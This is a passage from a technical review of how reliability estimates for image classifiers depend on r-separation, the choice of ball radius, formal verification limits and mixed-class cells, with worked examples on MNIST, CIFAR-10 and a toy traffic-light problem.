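Sampling evenly across a cell assumes that every input in it is equally likely. This is more plausible in a small cell, because the operational profile has less room to change. In the toy problem, one width from the centre of a bump, the height of the bump changes by about 2% across a cell with a side of 0.004 and by 4% across one with a side of 0.008, and both changes are negligible. For images, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel value change by up to 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and a radius of 0.3 by up to 76. Ordinary camera noise is the kind of variation that would justify even sampling, but it is rarely that strong.

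Small cells are also easier to verify formally. If a verification program proves that a network is correct throughout a ball, and the label is right, the failure probability there is exactly zero. Sampling cannot show this, because 1,000 samples without an error only establish with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.3%.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the simplest way to construct such a proof. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take in the ball. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every unit in the first layer, then in the second, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the verifier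 can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, but the time this takes grows exponentially in the worst case. A larger ball starts with wider ranges, which widen further from layer to layer, so it usually needs more cases.

A proof for one radius also covers every smaller ball around the same point. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual way to find the largest radius a verifier can prove, which is to try a series of radii and narrow the range between the largest one that succeeds and the smallest one that fails.

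*FocusBranch* (2026) reports that verification succeeds less often as the region grows, though it uses a different distance, the number of pixels an attacker may change. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, the verifier succeeded on 99.8% of the candidate images for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five.

#### The radii that verifiers can handle

For ℓ∞ distance, the best recent evidence comes from an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems based on six image classifiers. The problems' creator had first run a leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

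| Dataset and network | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved correct throughout the ball | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 (0.008) | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 (0.008) | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 (0.031) | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 (0.031) | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 (0.004) | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
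| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 (0.004) | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the verifier ran out of time more often at the smaller radius, but the networks also differed, so this doesn't mean that small balls are harder to verify. The creator trained each network to be verifiable at its own radius, and training for a larger radius seems to produce a network that is easier to analyse but less accurate. For the competition, he picked 60 cases, deliberately including many hard ones, and the best verifier solved 38. Another set of problems in the same competition uses small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a radius of only 1/255.

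Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which is more than three times the largest radius in the table. Greyscale digits are much easier. Melis and colleagues report that a specially trained network was provably correct on 93.98% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3, the same radius Dong and colleagues use for MNIST.

These results depend on special training, but an assessor usually has to evaluate a classifier that someone else has trained. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that networks trained to be verifiable generally do far worse on unaltered images. At 8/255, the networks in the table classify only about 57% of such images correctly, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues tested got 93.81% right. Replacing a classifier with one that is easier to verify could therefore raise the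 pmi.

Time is also a constraint. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of six hours for each set of problems, enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, verifying one ball in each of the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells that Zhao and colleagues evaluated would take 57 days.

Where the verifier can't verify a whole cell, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a partial proof, counting the proved part of the cell as correct and, to be safe, the rest as wrong. (Both reliability papers say to set the failure probability to the proved proportion, but they must mean the unproved proportion.) This works in two dimensions, where a proof for 95% of the radius covers about 90% of the cell. In 3,072 dimensions, a proof for 99% of the radius covers only $0.99^{3072}$ of the cell, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion.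 The assessor would have to count almost the whole cell as wrong, so for images a proof is useful only if it covers the whole cell.

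## What goes wrong when a cell contains more than one class

Larger cells need less computing and fewer labels, but they are more likely to straddle a boundary between classes. If such a cell contains data points with different labels, the method counts the whole cell as a failure, which can only raise the estimated pmi. If the cell's data points all come from one class, or it has none, the problem goes unnoticed and the estimated pmi can be too high or too low.

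### When the data reveal the conflict

Scoring a cell as certain failure replaces its true failure probability $\lambda_i$ with 1. This adds $\mathrm{Op}_i(1-\lambda_i)$ to the pmi, which is at most the cell's operational probability. The toy problem's grid has 62,500 cells, so the average cell has an operational probability of 0.0016%. Zhao and colleagues report a pmi of 0.4891%, and about 300 average cells would need conflicting labels to double that estimate. The rule raises the pmi more in a heavily used cell, where a single wrong label is enough to trigger it.

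The rule will rarely apply, because the method makes the cell's side smaller than the distance between the closest differently labelled data points. No cell can therefore contain conflicting labels from the dataset used to estimate r. In the toy problem, the side is 0.004 and the closest such points are 0.008026 apart, so none of the 62,500 cells can contain conflicting labels from that dataset, even if hundreds of them contain both classes.

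Every mixed cell is hidden when an assessor first applies the method, because conflicts can appear only when new labelled data arrive. Dong and colleagues expect such data to arrive during operation, but this is a slow way to find mixed cells. The probability that a new input forms a closer differently labelled pair than any before it is at most $2/(n+1)$.

### When the data show only one class

Suppose 80% of a cell belongs to class A and 20% to class B, and inputs fall evenly across the cell. All the data points in the cell belong to A, so the method labels the whole cell A. The table compares the true failure probabilities of three classifiers with those the method records.

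| Classifier | True failure probability | Recorded failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 0% | 20% |
| Right on all of A and half of B | 10% | 10% |
| Outputs A everywhere | 20% | 0% |

The ranking is reversed, so an assessor choosing between the first and last classifiers on this evidence would pick the one that never recognises B. If A is green and B is red in the traffic-light version of the toy problem, the classifier with no recorded failures would call every red light in the cell green, which is the dangerous kind of error.

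The size of the error follows from what happens in the B part, since the method scores the A part correctly. An output of B there is right, but the method counts it as wrong. An output of A is wrong, but the method counts it as right. Any third class is wrong either way. If B fills a share $b$ of the cell, and the classifier outputs B on a share $p_B$ of that part and A on a share $p_A$, then

$$\text{recorded} - \text{true} = b\,(p_B - p_A).$$

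Good classifiers therefore look worse than they are and bad ones look better, by up to the whole share $b$.

If the cell contains a single data point, there is a 20% probability that the point comes from B. The cell is then labelled B, and the perfect classifier's recorded failure probability is 80%. Averaged over both possible labels, its recorded failure probability is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. The classifier that always outputs A averages 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 100% = 20%, which is correct. Over many mixed cells with one data point each, the errors in the recorded probabilities would cancel out for this classifier but not for the perfect one.

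This averaging doesn't happen in empty cells, because the classifier's own most frequent output decides the label. The perfect classifier always gets 20% and the one that outputs A everywhere always gets 0%. At least 92% of the cells in the toy problem are empty, so this is probably the more common situation.

### How large the error could be

To make a rough estimate for the toy problem, we first count the cells on the boundary. Suppose the classes meet along a straight line across the unit square, parallel to two of its sides. With cells of side 0.004, the line passes through 250 of the 62,500 cells, or 0.4% of the area. With cells of side 0.008, it passes through 125 of 15,625, or 0.8%. A slanted line can pass through almost twice as many.

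If inputs were spread evenly, scoring all these cells as certain failures would raise a pmi of about 0.49% by at most 0.4 percentage points on the finer grid and 0.8 on the coarser one. Hidden conflicts have a smaller effect. When a line cuts a cell at a random position, the smaller part averages a quarter of the cell. If all the boundary cells were empty, a perfect classifier would therefore be recorded as failing on about 0.1% of inputs on the finer grid and 0.2% on the coarser one.

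The table assumes that boundary cells receive as many inputs as other cells, but inputs are not spread evenly. Zhao and colleagues note that the boundary runs near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common. Their results give a rough idea of the difference. The plain average of the cells' failure probabilities is 0.2982%, while the average weighted by use is 0.4891%, so failures tend to lie in cells that receive about 1.6 times the average amount of use.

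| | Side 0.004 | Side 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells on the boundary | 250 | 125 |
| Share of the area | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Estimated share of use | 0.66% | 1.3% |
| Recorded failures of a perfect classifier | 0.16% | 0.33% |

On these assumptions, a classifier that never errs would get a pmi of one third of the reported value on the finer grid and two thirds on the coarser grid. An assessor could not use such a model to support a claim of one error in 1,000 inputs, however good the classifier was.

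Shrinking the cells reduces the error only in proportion to their side length. In any number of dimensions $d$, a flat boundary parallel to a face of the unit cube crosses one layer of cells, and that layer's share of the volume equals the side length of a cell. Halving the side length halves this share but multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$.

### A gap between the classes but not in the density

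The estimate above assumes that the classes touch, which r-separation rules out. Some evidence suggests that the toy classes have a gap between them. If $n$ points were spread evenly over the square and the classes met along a straight line of length 1, the expected number of differently labelled pairs within an ℓ∞ distance $\delta$ would be $n^2\delta^3$. For 4,674 points and a distance of 0.008026, that is about 11 pairs. In the data, no differently labelled pair is closer than 0.008026, so either there is a gap or inputs are unusually rare near the boundary.

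A gap between the classes doesn't remove the recorded failures of a perfect classifier, because the model's estimate of the operational profile is almost as dense inside the gap as on either side. This is because the estimate is made of bell-shaped bumps with a width of 0.2, which is 25 times the distance between the classes. A straight gap 0.008 wide would receive about 0.8% of the estimated use, or 1.3% near the middle, where the density is higher. Both figures exceed the entire reported pmi, even though r-separation implies that no input ever falls in the gap.

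Every classifier must switch from one class to the other somewhere. A perfect one switches inside the gap, so the cells where it switches contain two different outputs. The method counts the less frequent output as an error and multiplies that error by an estimated probability that should be zero. The figures of 0.16% and 0.33% therefore apply to a perfect classifier with or without a gap, as long as the cells where it switches are empty.

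Strictly speaking, the two assumptions contradict each other. A bell-shaped bump never falls to zero, so under the estimated profile every point in the square is a possible input and would have a class. On a straight path from a red point to a green one, the class would have to change somewhere. Two possible inputs of different classes could then be arbitrarily close together, so r would be zero.

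Each assumption is reasonable by itself. Zhao and colleagues chose the width of the bumps by cross-validation, testing how well different widths predicted data points left out of the estimate. Narrower bumps could show the gap, but there are too few data points for them. If 4,674 points were spread evenly, a circle of radius 0.004 would contain only 0.23 of them on average, and bumps that small would produce isolated spikes. An assessor could instead set the density between the classes to zero by hand, but would need to know that the gap is real and where it is.

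### Digits that people read differently

A ball around an image can contain more than one class even if no real input of another class falls inside it. Some altered images in the ball may look to people like a different class, although the dataset contains nothing like them.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such images in MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They called them invariance-based adversarial examples: the image's true class changes but the classifier's output does not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), adding a larger radius, images altered by hand and a test of a provably robust classifier.

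Their program starts with a test image and searches the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then changes the brightness of each pixel in the original towards that of the match, by at most the permitted radius. At a radius of 0.3, a white pixel can fade from 1 to 0.7 and a black one can brighten from 0 to 0.3, which is enough to dim an old stroke and draw a faint new one.

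The researchers altered 100 randomly chosen test images in this way. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70% of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

| ℓ∞ radius | Changed by program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
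| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the participants gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Careless labelling therefore does not explain the changes in the table.

The 21% may be too high for the stated threshold. A table in the 2019 paper gives the same figure, but the text reports that people agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 100 images and on the original digit for 74. Even 14% is a lot for balls that are supposed to have a single label. For a parallel experiment that limited the number of changed pixels, the 2020 paper reports 55 successes, 34 failures and 18 images without a consensus, a total of 107 for 100 images. The tables probably count every image for which a new digit was the most common answer.

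#### A proof of the wrong answer

One test used a classifier whose developers had proved that it outputs the correct digit throughout a ball of radius 0.4 around at least 87% of MNIST test images. It gave the original digit for 96% of the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius. But its output matched people's labels for only 63% of those images (60% in the paper's introduction) and for 12% of the 50 images altered by hand.

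The proof is valid, but it guarantees the centre's label throughout the ball. If people see a different digit elsewhere in the ball, the classifier is provably wrong there. Tramèr and colleagues describe the general dilemma using the distance from an image to the nearest alteration that changes its class. A classifier that is robust beyond this distance misclassifies the altered image, but one that is robust only up to this distance may still change its output when a larger alteration leaves the class unchanged.

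A distance measure that put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class would avoid the dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification, because an assessor who had one could classify any image perfectly by comparing it with a single example of each class.

Training for robustness made the problem worse. An ordinary network gave the same label as people for 33% of the program's successful alterations at radius 0.3, while a network trained against attacks of that size did so for none. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained for radii below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than the ordinary one.

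#### What this means for the measured separation

Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 for MNIST, which meets the model's condition because it is below the estimated r of 0.369. But people saw a different digit in a substantial minority of the images altered within that radius.

These results don't refute r-separation for MNIST itself. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost entirely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not contain their altered images. The measured distance of 0.737 may be correct for such digits but a poor guide to digits in general. When the researchers added small rotations and shifts to the training images, robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often.

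The same doubt applies to the radius of 0.1 that Dong and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255 (0.098) reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. In another experiment they cite, a change of 16/255 (0.063) made a photograph of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and cats and shower curtains are both classes in ImageNet.

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours left it recognisable, but the fourth alteration turned it into another class. Any ball large enough to include the harmless changes also includes the harmful one, so no radius separates them. They propose measuring how far an alteration moves an image towards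 training images of other classes, so that direction matters as well as size.

### Random samples and worst-case proofs

Supporters of the reliability model have a good reply to the experiments on digits. Tramèr and colleagues searched for their images, whereas the model samples points at random. If the images that change class take up a negligible share of the ball, they will hardly affect an average over random samples. A worst-case proof, by contrast, covers every point in the ball, so it holds only if the classifier gets these images wrong.

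A simple calculation supports this for images. Suppose an image changes class when the pixels of a new stroke move, on average, more than half the ball's radius in the right direction. A random point in the ball moves each pixel independently, so the movements tend to cancel out. The table shows the share of the ball in which the class changes.

| Pixels in the stroke | Share of the ball |
|---|---|
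| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.003% |
| 100 | about 1 in $10^{19}$ |

Many strokes could change the class, so their combined share of the ball is larger than the share of any one. But even a billion strokes of 100 pixels would fill only about one part in 10 billion of the ball. The reply is weaker for short strokes. A change to 20 pixels would by itself alter the average by up to 3 in 100,000, which matters to an assessor supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000. The reply fails for tabular data with only a few columns, where a mixed cell can easily be split 80/20 between classes.

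Neither human study tested the reply directly, because the participants labelled only original digits and deliberately altered ones. A simple test would be to ask people to label random points from the balls. Tramèr and colleagues do note that a random alteration as large as the one that produced the shower curtain has no visible meaning.

Zhang and Sun provide theoretical support in their work on classifiers that may give a different output on a small share $\kappa$ of each ball. They proved that the best such classifier still has a constant output in a smaller cube around each input where it meets this condition. In $n$ dimensions, the radius of that cube is

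$$\varepsilon\left(1-(2\kappa)^{1/n}\right).$$

With $\kappa$ at 10%, this is 55% of the original radius in two dimensions but 0.05% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In high dimensions, tolerating a few errors therefore removes nearly all of the need to extend one label across a boundary. On the high-dimensional datasets studied, the estimated upper bound on accuracy under the tolerant definition was close to the bound on ordinary accuracy and more than 27% above the bound for worst-case robustness.

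The tolerant definition still favours the majority class in a mixed region. Zhang and Sun also proved that the best classifier under this definition always gives an input the most common output in the surrounding ball. It would therefore label a small patch of class B inside a region of class A as A, just as the classifier that outputs A everywhere does.

Some papers still use worst-case definitions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts a CIFAR-10 image as robustly classified only if every image within 8/255 of it gets the same label. That radius is less than a third of the one in the reliability model, so the ball is less likely to contain another class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a classifier's output the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over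 to large ones. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues had already found that training at a radius of 0.2 made networks worse at noticing when changes of 0.3 or more had turned an image into a different digit.

An assessor who replaces sampling with a formal proof, an option in both reliability papers, therefore needs to choose the radius more carefully. If the classifier is already trained, a proof over a ball that contains a few images of another class changes the estimate very little. But a developer who trains the classifier to make such proofs possible may teach it to ignore real differences between classes.

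Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because samples drawn uniformly from the ball miss ambiguous digits that people do write as well as altered digits that nobody will ever write. Suppose that 1% of the real inputs in the ball around a handwritten 3 are untidy 5s, and that images like them fill one part in $10^{19}$ of the ball. Random samples will practically never include one. If the classifier labels all of these 5s as 3s, the assessor will record a failure probability of zero when the true one is 1%. To count these failures, the assessor would have to draw samples from real use.

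## How studies have chosen the radius, and other ways to choose it

Most studies that rely on r-separation choose a radius by finding the closest pair of data points with different labels, halving the distance between them to estimate r, and rounding down. This procedure is quick, but it gives only an upper limit. Every smaller radius also meets the model's condition, and the estimated failure rate can depend heavily on which radius the assessor picks.

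### Two versions of the image experiments

Zhao and colleagues first applied the procedure to images that they had compressed with an autoencoder. In the compressed space, the estimated r for MNIST was 0.1003 and they chose a cell radius of 0.100. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 0.1947 and they chose 0.125, without explaining the wider margin.

These distances can't be compared with pixel distances. Training determines where an autoencoder places each image, so a second training run would give a different r. The published evidence for r-separation also concerns pixels, and compression may bring different classes closer together. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, compressed each image to 8 numbers, clustered the results and scored the clusters from 0 to 1, where 1 means every cluster contains a single class. MNIST scored 0.566 and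 CIFAR-10 only 0.105. Clusters are much larger than cells, so small cells might still contain a single class each, but a CIFAR-10 image's position in the compressed space seems only weakly related to its class.

The tests used balls of pixel values, to which the radii of 0.100 and 0.125 do not apply. The researchers based the radius of these balls on the pixel separation but did not report it. Dong and colleagues dropped the compressed cells and reported the pixel balls directly. The estimated r was 0.369 for MNIST, with a radius of 0.300, and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.100.

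The estimated failure rates changed a great deal between the two versions.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 2.35% | 8.5% |
| Estimated pmi, first version | 3.65% | 23.4% |
| Estimated pmi, revised version | 0.047% | 31.5% |

The classifiers have almost identical training and test errors in both papers, so they are probably the same networks or very similar ones. Yet the MNIST estimate fell by a factor of 77. We can't attribute the drop to the radius, because the researchers also changed how they selected and weighted the balls.

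The revised MNIST figure looks too low at any radius. Without added noise, the network misclassified 0.51% of the 60,000 training images and 2.35% of the 10,000 test images, or 0.77% of all 70,000. The estimate is one-sixteenth of that rate. Random noise seldom corrects that many errors, so the difference probably comes from the weights or the use of reconstructed images.

### Balls around reconstructed images

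In the revised version, each ball surrounds the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image instead of the original. Let δ be the ℓ∞ distance between the original and its reconstruction. A ball of radius ε around the reconstruction fits inside a ball of radius δ + ε around the original, so the size limits apply to δ + ε instead of ε alone. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, δ must be below 0.112 for the measured separation of 0.212 to rule out other classes in the ball.

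Few reconstructions are likely to be that close. For images compressed to 8 numbers, Huang and colleagues report a reconstruction loss of 27.13 on MNIST and 168.44 on CIFAR-10. These are too large to be averages over pixel values between 0 and 1, so they are presumably sums of squared differences over a whole image. In that case, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.16 on MNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ distance must be larger than this, because it is the largest difference in the image. A typical CIFAR-10 reconstruction would then be further from its original than the closest two images with different labels are from each other.

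The autoencoder that Dong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 kept 16 numbers and may do somewhat better. The measured separation no longer supports the label of a blurred image, although the label could well be right, since a blurred picture of a ship may still look like a ship. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the autoencoder only to estimate how common each kind of image is. They centre their balls on the original test images, which seems the better choice.

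### Robots, and a search for errors

Dong and colleagues also tested a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and its docking cage. They chose a radius of 0.06 "according to the r-separation distance" but did not report r. The balls again surround reconstructions. The reported loss on test images is about 0.003. If this is a mean squared difference, a typical pixel value is off by 0.055, and an original practically never lies inside its own ball, because that requires all 196,608 of its pixel values to be within 0.06 of the reconstruction's.

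Before measuring r, the researchers removed all images with more than one label. They mention the alternative of labelling each one by its dominant object, such as the one that takes up the most space. But as the vehicle turns from a pipe towards a barrel, the dominant object changes between two successive frames that are almost identical, so the estimated r would be close to zero. Removing images with several labels avoids this, but the vehicle will still see pipes and barrels together, and the chosen radius is not justified for those scenes.

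In another study, a physical ground vehicle recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The paper reports the accuracy of its networks but not the radius.

Huang and colleagues instead used r-separation to find adversarial examples and retrain the classifier on them. They say they calculated their radii from the separation distance, but the radii are far below r for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares the choices of radius, using the r measured in pixel space where a study does not give its own.

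| Use | Dataset | Estimated r | Radius | Radius ÷ r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability model, first version (compressed space) | MNIST | 0.1003 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Reliability model, first version (compressed space) | CIFAR-10 | 0.1947 | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| Reliability model, revised version | MNIST | 0.369 | 0.300 | 0.81 |
| Reliability model, revised version | CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.94 |
| Search for adversarial examples | MNIST | 0.369 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
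| Search for adversarial examples | SVHN | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Search for adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The last three radii are nearly the same as the usual attack radii for these datasets, so r probably served only as a check that they were not too large. Small radii suit the method because training on an altered image whose true class has changed would teach the network a mistake, and because the method is designed to favour alterations that are hard to see.

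Several of the same researchers used a cell radius of 0.3 for MNIST in one paper and 0.1 in another. They justified both choices by r-separation, and both are consistent with it.

### Random noise at exactly r

Siedel and colleagues set the radius to r itself, without rounding. They added random noise to test images, changing each pixel value by up to r, and measured the loss of accuracy as a proportion of the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier could in theory avoid any loss at this radius. The method also doesn't require knowing what noise occurs in practice.

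They tested networks on CIFAR-10 at eight noise levels and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives results for a network with standard training and one trained on images with noise of up to 0.07.

| Noise radius in the test | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| 0.01 | 91.5% | 88.7% |
| 0.02 | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| 0.03 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
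| 0.05 | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| 0.07 | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| 0.106 (r) | 59.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.15 | 37.5% | 77.3% |

Siedel and colleagues did not find the sharp drop in accuracy at r that one might expect if r were a natural threshold. The standard network loses about 4.9 percentage points of accuracy for each additional 0.01 of noise, both just below and just above r. The network trained with noise does get worse more quickly above r, but the point where the decline steepens shifts with the training noise. Networks trained at 0.03 or 0.05 decline steeply before r, and one trained at r is still 86.1% accurate at 0.15.

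We should expect no break at r. The value of r comes from a single pair of images, while the average CIFAR-10 image is 0.479 from the nearest image of another class. Random noise also rarely moves an image towards any particular other image. So r has no special significance for most images, and the network's accuracy depends on where its own decision boundaries lie.

The reliability model's condition allows any radius below r, but the estimated failure rate depends on which one the assessor chooses. If the test images resemble real use and the assessor gives each ball equal weight, the standard network's estimated failure rate would be 8.3% with a radius near zero, 10.8% at 0.03 and 40.7% just below r.

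The choice of radius can also change which of two networks does better. The standard network is at least as accurate as the other up to a radius of 0.03, but the other is better from 0.05 onwards. Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal at a radius of 0.1. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks had a much lower estimated pmi than the standard one (9.7% against 31.5%), although its test error was nearly twice as high (16.3% against 8.5%). Users with clean images might well be better off with the standard network.

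Siedel and colleagues conclude that noise tests also work at other radii, and advise testing with the corruptions found in the application when these are known. They also found r to be a poor guide for choosing training noise. In the two-dimensional problem, the best training noise was 0.007, almost twice r. On CIFAR-10, training with noise at r lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.7% to 86.1%.

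### Leaving out the closest pairs

Several alternatives replace or adjust the closest-pair rule. Six readings from the traffic-light sensor illustrate how they work: red lights at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.37, and green ones at 0.53, 0.80 and 0.90. The closest red and green readings are 0.16 apart, so the closest-pair estimate of r is 0.08.

Adding a reading of 0.52 labelled red, only 0.01 from a green reading, lowers the estimated r to 0.005. An assessor could discard a few such points before taking the minimum, as Yang and colleagues did with three SVHN images.

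Chowdhury and Urner (2021) offer a more principled version in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. They define a distribution's margin rate as the probability that an input lies within a given distance of the boundary between the classes. Where there is a gap between the classes, the boundary runs midway through it. The assessor chooses a tolerance, such as 1 in 10,000, and uses a radius at which the margin rate does not exceed it. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, at this radius, the most accurate classifier's robust error is within the tolerance of the lowest possible robust error, and the most robust classifier's ordinary error is within the tolerance of the lowest possible ordinary error.

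Suppose one light in 10,000 is faulty and gives a reading in the gap, below 0.45 if it is red and above 0.45 if it is green. Red and green readings can then be arbitrarily close, so r is zero. But only 1 input in 10,000 lies within 0.05 of the boundary, so an assessor who accepts that share can keep a radius of 0.05.

The tolerated inputs still occur in use, however. The classifier may be wrong on all of them without the model counting the errors, so the assessor should add at least their share to the estimated pmi. The three SVHN images were about 4 in 100,000 of the training set, which is too many for a claim of 1 in 100,000 unless the assessor can show that the labels were wrong. When the labels are right, a close pair is the best evidence that the classes are not separated, so the assessor should not discard it as an outlier.

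Training with a radius above the permitted limit can also cause serious problems. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, for some separated distributions, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs at any radius above the limit.

### A radius for each point

A single radius has to be small enough for the part of the input space where the classes are closest. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with two clusters of one class, one close to the other class and one far from it. A radius large enough for the distant cluster makes differently labelled balls overlap near the close one. Avoiding that overlap requires a smaller radius, which leaves most of the space around the distant cluster unused.

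Chowdhury and Urner therefore give each data point its own radius, a fraction $c$ of the distance to its nearest differently labelled neighbour. If $c$ is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap. Two such points at distance $D$ each have a nearest differently labelled neighbour no further away than $D$, so their radii add up to at most $D$. With $c = 1/2$, the six readings get these radii:

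| Reading | Label | Distance to nearest other colour | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | red | 0.43 | 0.215 |
| 0.20 | red | 0.33 | 0.165 |
| 0.37 | red | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 0.53 | green | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 0.80 | green | 0.43 | 0.215 |
| 0.90 | green | 0.53 | 0.265 |

Together these balls cover the range from 0 to 1 except the point 0.45, while balls with a fixed radius of 0.08 leave 16% of the range uncovered. A mislabelled point also does less damage, because it shrinks only the balls of points for which it is the nearest differently labelled neighbour.

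Chowdhury and Urner use random points from such balls as extra training data, and prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on them still approaches perfect accuracy when every input has one correct label. A reliability assessor could draw test points the same way. Balls with the same label can overlap, so the assessor would have to average over randomly chosen balls instead of summing over the cells of a partition.

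Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri go further and drop the requirement that the region be a ball. If $\mathcal{X}^{-}$ is the set of inputs of the other class, the region around an input $x$ is

$$V_x^{\kappa} = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x, x') < \kappa\,\mathrm{dist}(x', \mathcal{X}^{-})\}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the region around $x$ contains every point that is closer to $x$ than to the other class. For a red reading of 0.20, with green readings starting at 0.50, the region runs from 0 to 0.35. With $\kappa = 1/2$, it stops at 0.30, which leaves some room for error. There is a proof that no other choice of regions can be strictly larger everywhere and still allow a classifier to keep the best possible accuracy. But the definition uses all possible inputs of the other class, and an assessor has only a sample.

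*Voronoi cells* depend only on the sample, with each data point's cell containing all the inputs closer to it than to any other data point. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) recommends them over balls for training because they fill the whole space, adapt to the data, and never overlap. For reliability, another advantage would be that no cell is empty. With distance measures other than straight-line distance, the cells can have awkward shapes, and checking whether a point belongs to one requires a search for nearby data points of the other classes.

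The more serious objection is that Voronoi cells give every input the label of its nearest data point, so the assessor would be judging the classifier against a nearest-neighbour classifier. That may be acceptable in two dimensions, since Siedel and colleagues found the nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate on the toy data than a random forest that got 99.5% right. But label errors of even a few tenths of a percent would be large compared with the reported pmi of 0.49%. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image in ℓ∞ distance has the right label only 18% of the time, so most of the assessor's labels would be wrong.

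Point-specific balls have a milder form of the same weakness. Their average radius would be about 0.24 on CIFAR-10, more than twice r, and 0.495 on MNIST. A change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any digit uniformly grey, so a typical MNIST ball would contain pictures with no readable digit. The balls are largest where the sample contains the fewest points of other classes, which may be where future inputs will be most surprising.

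### Regions built from clusters

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, base the regions on clusters of similar data points. They use k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly moving each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. They start with as many clusters as classes, then split any cluster that contains several labels until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster then defines a region whose radius is the distance from the cluster's centre to its furthest member.

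The algorithm may separate the six readings into three red and three green at the first attempt. The red cluster then has centre 0.223 and radius 0.147, so its region runs from 0.077 to 0.37. The green region runs from 0.53 to 0.957. Neither region covers the gap between 0.37 and 0.53, where the sample contains no evidence about the label.

But k-means starts from randomly chosen centres, and another start can put 0.53 in the same cluster as the red readings. After two more divisions, 0.37 and 0.53 are each in a cluster of their own with a radius of zero. The same data can therefore produce quite different regions. In a pure cluster, only the data points are known to share a label, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that the edges of a cluster may contain inputs of other classes. In more than one dimension, the balls around two separate clusters can also overlap.

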